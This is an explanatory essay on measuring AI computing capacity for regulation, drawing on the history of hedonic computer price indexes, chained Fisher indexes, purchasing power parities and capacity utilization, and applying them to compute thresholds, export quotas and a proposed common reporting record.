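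IBM's economists described their work in the January 1986 issue of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1986). They collected list prices, speeds and memory sizes for 67 large and medium processors sold between 1972 and 1984, and fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = constant + 0.78 × log(speed) + 0.22 × log(memory) + terms for year and technology

In any one year, a processor that was 10% faster than another, with the same memory and technology, cost almost 8% more. The last terms pick up price changes that speed and memory don't explain. They also allow for old and new designs selling at different prices for the same performance, because the prices of old machines didn't fall immediately when better ones came out.

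Suppose a processor costs $100,000 one year, and the next year's model has twice the speed, 1.5 times the memory and a price of $110,000. The equation implies that the new model would have cost about $188,000 at the first year's prices:

$100,000 × 2^0.78 × 1.5^0.22 ≈ $188,000

So the price of a given amount of computer fell by 41%, although the price on the box rose by 10%.

IBM's economists compared processors using a measure similar to the H100-equivalent. Manufacturers rated processors in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), but one design might need more instructions than another to do the same job. The economists therefore used "equivalent MIPS", which corrected for this and expressed every speed on the scale of the IBM 370. A processor that ran at 10 MIPS but needed 1.5 times as many instructions as the 370 counted as 6.7 equivalent MIPS. These ratings existed only for IBM and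 three makers of compatible machines, so the study excluded other manufacturers. The ratings also depended on choosing a typical mix of jobs, which the economists admitted was difficult.

BEA tested the equation on 187 models from 17 manufacturers and got coefficients of 0.76 for speed and 0.12 for memory. It called the results similar, which is reasonable for speed but overstates the similarity for memory.

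#### What the index did to output

The computer price index fell 83% between 1972 and 1984, according to Foss, Manser and Young (1993) in *Introduction to "Price Measurements and Their Uses"*. A business that spent the same amount on computers in both years would have bought the same quantity under the old assumption of constant prices, but almost six times as much in 1984 under the new index. Using the index raised estimated growth of the whole economy for 1982–88 from 3.8% to 4.1% a year.

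### The quarrel over the index

Edward Denison, a former associate director of BEA, was one of the index's main critics. In the closing debate of a 1990 workshop, published as *Panel Discussion* (Denison, Hulten and colleagues), he called the index "neither fish nor fowl" because it measured neither what a computer cost to make nor what it added to production. He gave the example of two new models that both do twice the work of an old one, one with half the labor and the other with twice as much. The index would treat them as equal.

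He also thought that the extra computers mattered less than the first ones, because as prices fell, people bought machines for uses that hadn't been worth paying for before. BEA nevertheless valued each unit of computing power the same. The same criticism applies to H100-equivalents, which count a chip the same whether it trains a frontier model or ranks advertisements.

The Harvard economist Zvi Griliches answered that statisticians already adjust for quality everywhere, as they must when a coffee brand puts more chicory in the mixture. He saw no difference in principle between chicory and the size of a disk. Other prices might be badly measured too, he said, but that was no reason to measure computers badly. He agreed that computers had too much effect on total output, and blamed the fixed weights that BEA used when it combined computers with other goods. Foss and colleagues report that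 none of the other panelists thought the index itself inappropriate, and that there was general agreement about the weights.

The argument returned in the late 1990s, when American growth sped up and some economists suspected that the price indexes were overstating it. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, replied for BEA. Their best evidence was a separate study of personal computers that used detailed sales data to follow each model's price. It found that desktop prices fell 30.6% a year between late 1994 and late 1998, close to the 31.0% fall in a hedonic index for the same computers. Landefeld and Grimm estimated that adjusting for quality added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

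More recent work has found errors in both directions. Economists told Postrel, in *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, that statisticians missed large price falls for computer chips after 2008 because list prices for old chips stopped falling when new ones came out. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, concludes that growth is overstated in industries that use computers and electronics as inputs, by about 0.3 percentage points for every 1% of spending that goes on them.

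#### Where AI chips lack prices

A hedonic index for AI chips would need prices for many models that compete for the same buyers. NVIDIA doesn't publish prices for its data center chips, and Google and Amazon use many of their own chips or rent them out. BEA had the same problem with computers that manufacturers kept for their own use or leased, and valued them at cost. Doing the same for AI chips would make Google's look cheaper than equally good NVIDIA chips, because NVIDIA's prices include its profit. Rental prices may be the best substitute, but the planned compute futures have shown that these are hard to collect.

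### Two chips, several answers

Suppose chip B has twice the speed of chip A and 1.1 times its memory bandwidth. One B chip could be worth anywhere from 1.1 to 2 A chips, depending on the weight given to each measure. If speed and bandwidth have equal weight, it is worth 1.55, and if speed has 80% of the weight, it is worth 1.82.

Economists take the weights from what buyers pay. But prices change, and in computing they change fastest for whatever is improving fastest. The table adds a third chip and uses invented market prices for one unit of each characteristic, where one unit is the amount chip A has.

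| Year | New chip | Speed | Bandwidth | Price per unit of speed | Price per unit of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1.1 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | C | 4 | 1.3 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

At year 1 prices, A is worth $20,000 and B is worth $31,000, so B counts as 1.55 As. At year 2 prices they are worth $16,000 and $21,200, and B counts as only 1.33. Neither year has a better claim than the other. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean:

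√(1.55 × 1.325) = 1.43

Chaining repeats this calculation for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results. By the same method, C is worth 1.43 Bs, so C counts as 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2.05 As.

| Method | Value of C in As |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, year 1 prices | 2.65 |
| Fixed weights, year 3 prices | 1.69 |
| Chained Fisher index | 2.05 |

Old prices give the highest figure because they put too much weight on speed, which has since become cheap. The American national accounts had the same problem. Denison calculated that by 1988 computers had more than three times as much weight in real output, measured at 1982 prices, as they had in actual spending. When BEA switched to a chained Fisher index in 1995, its estimate of annual growth since early 1991 fell by half a percentage point. Computers accounted for about three-fifths of the drop.

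Chaining also handles obsolete products. A fixed index requires a price for chip A in year 3, when nobody may be selling it, and different ways of estimating that price give different results. A chained index uses A's price only in years 1 and 2.

A price-weighted count would still make a poor legal threshold. Suppose a rule covered clusters worth at least 1,400 As, weighted by current prices. A cluster of 1,000 Bs would count as 1,550 As at year 1 prices but 1,325 at year 2 prices, so the rule would stop covering the same chips because speed got cheaper. Fixing the weights in the law would prevent that, but the weights would become less accurate each year. H100-equivalents avoid both problems because they count only speed in one number format, and they would still work if the H100 were no longer sold.

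### Comparing prices between countries

Statisticians compare economies using purchasing power parities (PPPs) instead of exchange rates, which are a bad guide to what money buys because housing and haircuts aren't traded across borders. If a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 300 crowns elsewhere, the PPP is 3 crowns to the dollar. If the exchange rate is 6 crowns to the dollar, the other country's economy looks twice as large at the PPP as at the exchange rate.

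Choosing the basket again means choosing weights, because people in different countries buy different things. Statisticians average the results from each country's own basket, then adjust the averages so that comparing two countries directly gives the same result as comparing them through a third.

Collecting the prices takes years. The International Comparison Programme began in 1968 as a research project of the UN and the University of Pennsylvania, funded by the Ford Foundation and the World Bank, according to the United Nations (2023). It became a permanent program with a three-year cycle only in 2016. The World Bank has published 2021 results for 176 economies and 45 categories of spending, and has extrapolated the PPPs to 2022 and 2023. In 2011, 199 economies took part, according to the World Bank's *Update on the ICP 2021 and 2024 Cycles*.

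The UN Statistical Commission (2021) records that the 2017 results came out in May 2020, and that the pandemic then pushed the next round from 2020 to 2021. The delay in publishing the 2017 results matters little for the price of bread, but additions to AI computing capacity have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, they would become roughly nine times as large between the end of the survey year and publication.

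The same sum buys more computing where power and chips are cheap, so a dollar threshold, like the House bill's $100 million of computing, has the problem that purchasing power parities (PPPs) are meant to solve. But PPPs for computing would need similar chips on sale in each country. Export controls have kept NVIDIA's best chips mostly out of China, and few buyers elsewhere use Huawei's. Where no market offers both companies' chips, nobody can observe what buyers would pay for one instead of the other. An official can still compare the chips' speeds from specifications or tests.

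### Sustainable capacity

The US Federal Reserve estimates what factories, mines and utilities could produce, whatever they actually sell. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* define capacity as "sustainable maximum output", the most that a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough materials. The calculation in the Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* is simple:

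Capacity = output ÷ utilization

If an industry's output index is 100 and a survey finds that its plants are running at 80% of capacity, its capacity index is 125. The Federal Reserve then smooths the yearly figures with data on each industry's equipment.

This definition would suit computing. If well-run training reaches about 40% of peak speed, as Meta's did, a cluster that averages 36% is running at 90% of its sustainable capacity. An official who saw only the 36% figure might think the cluster had plenty of room for another large run.

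Utilization figures depend heavily on who answers the survey. For 14 years the Federal Reserve had both a private survey of large companies and a Census Bureau survey of individual plants, and the private survey gave higher rates on average. When the private survey ended, the Federal Reserve adjusted the Census figures upward so that a rate of 85% would mean about the same as it had before. Its published rates are still higher than the Census Bureau's. A regulator that changed its source of data on AI clusters would need a similar period of overlap.

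Factory managers have little reason to distort their answers, because no duty depends on them. But the owner of an AI cluster near a threshold would have a reason to overstate normal downtime, so sustainable capacity, like utilization, is a poor basis for deciding whether an individual company must report.

For some mining and petroleum industries the Federal Reserve has no utilization data, so it estimates capacity from past peaks in production. A regulator could similarly estimate a site's computing capacity from peaks in its electricity records. A site whose IT equipment averaged 80 MW for a month has at least 80 MW of usable capacity. For a new campus that is still filling up, this minimum could be far below the actual capacity.

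## How far the counts disagree, and how much that matters for a threshold

Suppose a developer announces a 1 GW data center campus. In December 2026 the site has 300 MW of facility power energized and a peak PUE of 1.3. Its only AI chips are NVIDIA B200s in NVL72 servers, and as many as this power can support are installed and running. The developer uses them all for a single 90-day training run in FP8, at 40% of their peak FP8 speed.

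### One campus through every count

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT load | 300 MW ÷ 1.3 | 231 MW |
| AI chips | 231 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | 110,500 |
| H100-equivalents | 110,500 × 5 ÷ 1.979 | 279,000 |
| Peak speed at FP8 | 110,500 × 5 × 10^15 | 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Peak speed at FP32 | 110,500 × 8 × 10^13 | 8.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | 5.5 × 10^20 × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

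NVIDIA rates the B200 at up to 1,200 watts in this server, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by the rest of the server and the network. The result is about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load, close to the estimate for Abilene. The 40% figure matches what Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

The 90-day run length is a choice. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because longer runs stop making economic sense. A nine-month run on this campus would use 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

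The next table applies the main rules and treaty proposals to the campus, along with a hypothetical law that would require every site of 1 GW or more to be registered.

| Rule | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU and US energy reporting, from 500 kW to 50 MW | Covered | Only an empty site |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Model passes after 13 hours | No plausible error |
| California and New York, 10^26 operations | Model passes after 5 days | No plausible error |
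| Revoked US order, 10^20 operations per second | Reportable | Counting at FP32 |
| Proposed treaty ban, 10^19 FLOP/s | Banned | Counting at FP32 |
| Proposed treaty bans, 10^27 FLOP | Banned | 20% utilization, or H100s in place of B200s |
| Invented 1 GW register | Not covered | Counting announced power |

The run exceeds California's threshold 17 times over, so it would still be above the threshold if the count were off by a factor of two. The bans at 10^27 FLOP are much closer to what the campus can do. With H100s on the same power, the run would total 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP and be legal under those bans. A different PUE doesn't change any of the results. At 1.4, the run would still use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

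### Turning errors into months

An error in a count moves the date on which a growing developer appears to cross a line. The size of the shift depends on how fast compute grows:

Time in years = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. The table uses that rate.

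| Source of error | Figures compared | Factor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP8 and FP32 | 62 | 31 months |
| Stage | 1 GW announced and 300 MW energized | 3.3 | 9 months |
| Chip type | B200s and the Ascend chips at Horinger | 2.5 | 7 months |
| Utilization | 40% and 20% | 2 | 5 months |
| Precision | FP8 and FP16 | 2 | 5 months |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 and 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 month |

FP32 produces by far the largest error, but a few words in a rule can remove it. A project's stage is the more serious problem in practice because the error it causes has no upper limit. Before the power arrives, the same campus is 1 GW in a press release and zero in a count of running chips. Errors also multiply, so someone who started from the press release and got the chip type, utilization and PUE wrong in the same direction could be off by a factor of 20, though some of the errors would usually cancel.

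A 1.4-fold error, the margin that covers 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates, equals two and a half months of growth. Errors of that size are common. For late 2026, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at both 1.1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, probably because it updated its pages at different times.

The fivefold rate is uncertain too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, so the two companies' compute may be growing between 4.5-fold and sixfold a year, although this includes compute for serving customers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which casts doubt on any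 trend built from outside estimates. Growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year if training runs stopped getting longer. At that rate, a 1.4-fold error would equal three months of growth, and a thirtyfold error, the gap between FP8 and FP32 on an H100, would equal more than two and a half years.

### Why a reporting line can be rough

A twofold error can only misplace a model whose true compute is within a factor of two of the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103–306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45–148 will have passed 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly halve the number of models covered. If the models between the two thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, counting every model at half its true compute would leave out about a sixth of those above 10^25 FLOP. The forecast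 dates from April 2025, so its totals may be well off, but the ratio between them is probably more reliable.

Mistakes at a reporting threshold are also easy to fix. A developer that files unnecessarily loses some staff time, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

Developers might respond to a line by aiming just below it. A growing developer that hides half its compute gains only about five months, which is little benefit for misleading a regulator. But some developers can reach the frontier while honestly staying under the line, as Anthropic has done with 10^26. McCandlish now wants a lower line, according to IT之家. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to cover more Claude models and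 thinks that is reasonable. A tenfold change is larger than any error in the ranking except FP32, so legislators should worry more about where they put a reporting line than about how exactly developers count.

Counting errors matter more when the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning also considered covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of covered models steadier from year to year. But one developer's count would then set the threshold for everyone. If that developer overstated its largest run by a factor of two, the threshold would double, and other companies' models that fell below it would no longer be covered.

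### Where the same errors break a rule

#### Caps and treaty ceilings

A cap gives developers a reason to train as close to it as they can, so many runs will fall within the count's margin of error. Suppose a law banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The developer of the invented campus could train in FP8, enter the B200's FP16 speed in the formula, and declare 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that was actually 70% over the cap.

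Drafters can allow for counting errors by setting the legal limit below the level they want to prevent. If counts can be too low by a factor of two, the limit has to be 5 × 10^26 FLOP to keep every run under 10^27, and honest developers lose half the compute they could safely have used. With the Commission's 30% margin, the limit could be 7.7 × 10^26. So under a cap, unlike a reporting threshold, better counting directly increases the compute developers can use.

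Undeclared machines also affect how well a treaty ceiling can be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips have no traceable owner, and think that inspectors couldn't fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. How quickly such a facility could break a treaty depends on the ceiling. At 40% of peak FP8 speed, 10,000 H100s would take a day and a half to reach the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would ban, but four years to reach 10^27. With 100,000 H100s, reaching 10^27 would take about five months. Enforcing a low ceiling therefore requires a nearly complete inventory of chips, while a high one can be enforced with some chips missing.

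#### Quotas

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering exports to China of NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Its rule sets an export quota for each chip of 50% of the number sold in the United States.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that NVIDIA had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. Under the cap, that would let China buy up to 850,000. If American purchases were actually 1.4 times that estimate, China could buy another 340,000, nearly as many as the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. CNAS's figure would rise from about 900,000 H200-equivalents to 2.3 million if officials licensed every chip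 that the rule newly allows.

NVIDIA can give BIS exact sales figures, so the government's error should be smaller than an outsider's. Knowing where buyers installed the chips is harder. The quota avoids the conversion problem because it compares each chip model only with itself. CNAS considers it more a statement of policy than a hard limit, since officials can approve exports above it.

#### Comparisons between countries

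John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. The cap would require counting both countries' compute in the same unit. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates that China has 2.5–2.8 million H100-equivalents. The US would have about 15 million if it holds three-quarters of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. China's total would then be 17–19% of America's, well over the cap.

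Those figures use FP8. Blackwell chips such as the B200 run twice as fast in a 4-bit format, and IFP estimates that they account for nearly two-thirds of NVIDIA's installed compute. If the same share applies to the American total and China's chips run no faster in 4-bit, counting in 4-bit would raise the US total to about 25 million and put China at 10–11%, almost exactly at the cap. IFP's estimate of the American lead over China if the US allowed unrestricted H200 exports also varied widely, from 6.7-fold to 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format.

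Even an agreed total can be misleading about what a country can train. A ChinaTalk article compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with 1.55 million mostly modern chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. In this example, only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because the second's chips would spend too much time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Errors also get into such comparisons easily. The article, for example, gives the B200's FP8 speed without sparsity as 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is double the real figure.

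Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the national total. It would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. Officials would have to measure one chip instead of a whole country's capacity, but the 10% margin is small, and outside estimates of the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B already differ by 6%.

### What a common record would contain

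Most of the large errors come from missing labels. A figure of "1 GW" is harmless if the reader knows what it refers to. A record with nine fields would be enough to recalculate every figure for the invented campus.

| Field | Entry for this campus |
|---|---|
| Unit | 110,500 B200 chips, at 2.53 H100-equivalents each |
| Precision | FP8, without sparsity |
| Boundary | 231 MW of critical IT load, 300 MW of facility power |
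| Stage | Energized, with chips installed and in use |
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Utilization | 40% of peak FP8 speed, averaged over the run |
| Owner | The company that owns the chips, and the landlord if different |
| User | The company that runs work on them, and its ultimate parent |
| Location | Street address and grid connection |

Counts of who has computing capacity can differ depending on whether they go by owner, user or location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* places about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the US, but notes that companies elsewhere can rent it. OpenAI rents most of its compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* has to convert the company's megawatts into chips by assuming that its purchases follow NVIDIA's sales mix.

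Regulators have begun to need all three answers to apply export rules. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to chips in foreign data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) explains that whether the rule applies can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent is located. A register of chip owners would not include such a customer.

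#### Partial proposals

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes part of this record, an itemized report for each model. For every activity, from preparing data to testing, the developer would describe the work, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. The total would include everything the developer uses to build the model, except free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society. Regulators could still count a free resource if the developer itself released it shortly before starting the model, so that a company couldn't publish a half-trained model to keep it out of the total.

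They would also count the training of a larger model used for distillation. They say the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines did the same, but the final version doesn't require it. With an itemized report, a regulator could adjust to that kind of change by adding or removing one line to get the new total.

Dean and Larsen's log of workloads already has several of the same fields. Neither proposal covers construction stages or facility power, which American power plant surveys handle well with status codes. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds little public data on which models developers trained on which hardware. A common record could supply this data by linking each training report to the sites where the training ran.

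#### Who could maintain it

Several bodies could take on part of the job. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already publish the international standard for calculating PUE, so they are a natural choice to maintain the definitions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects statistics from its members, which don't include China. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the same department as BIS and could test chips, though other countries might not trust ratios set by one government.

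Separating the definitions from the numbers would probably work best. Definitions can change slowly, and the UN's energy classification took decades to agree on. Conversion ratios need updating whenever a new chip comes out, so a small technical office could publish them every quarter, as the IEA does yearly for fuels. Epoch AI does much of this work now, but it cannot compel companies to answer. National regulators would hold the records.

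### Objections to a common record

The reporting burden is the weakest objection for sites, since a chip owner already knows most of the nine fields. Itemized training reports would take much more work, but only developers above a compute threshold would have to write them.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. McCandlish says that AI companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and that publishing Anthropic's figures has a drawback, although he thinks disclosure now matters more. A regulator could keep the entries confidential and publish only definitions, ratios and totals. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates security risks, and a list of the addresses of the world's best AI chips would attract thieves and spies. Officials could reduce this risk by storing the addresses separately from the other fields.

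Companies could also manipulate the record. Dean and Larsen worry most about developers that use outside compute that never enters the log, or label capabilities research as something else. They note that companies could do either without lying outright, and suggest requiring them to state explicitly that they don't. The user field would help with outside compute, because the cloud company renting out the chips would have to name the same developer in its own record.

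The last objection is that a standard would be tied to today's hardware. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that one FLOP on some newer designs does more computing per unit of data than a FLOP on a GPU, so comparing their speeds means comparing different kinds of work. The unit field records the number of chips of each model, so officials can redo the conversion if the hardware changes.

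Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, yet it improved the model a great deal. If reasoning training grows to most of the total, the same total FLOP will be a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Developers should report compute for each training stage separately so that regulators could later weight the stages differently.
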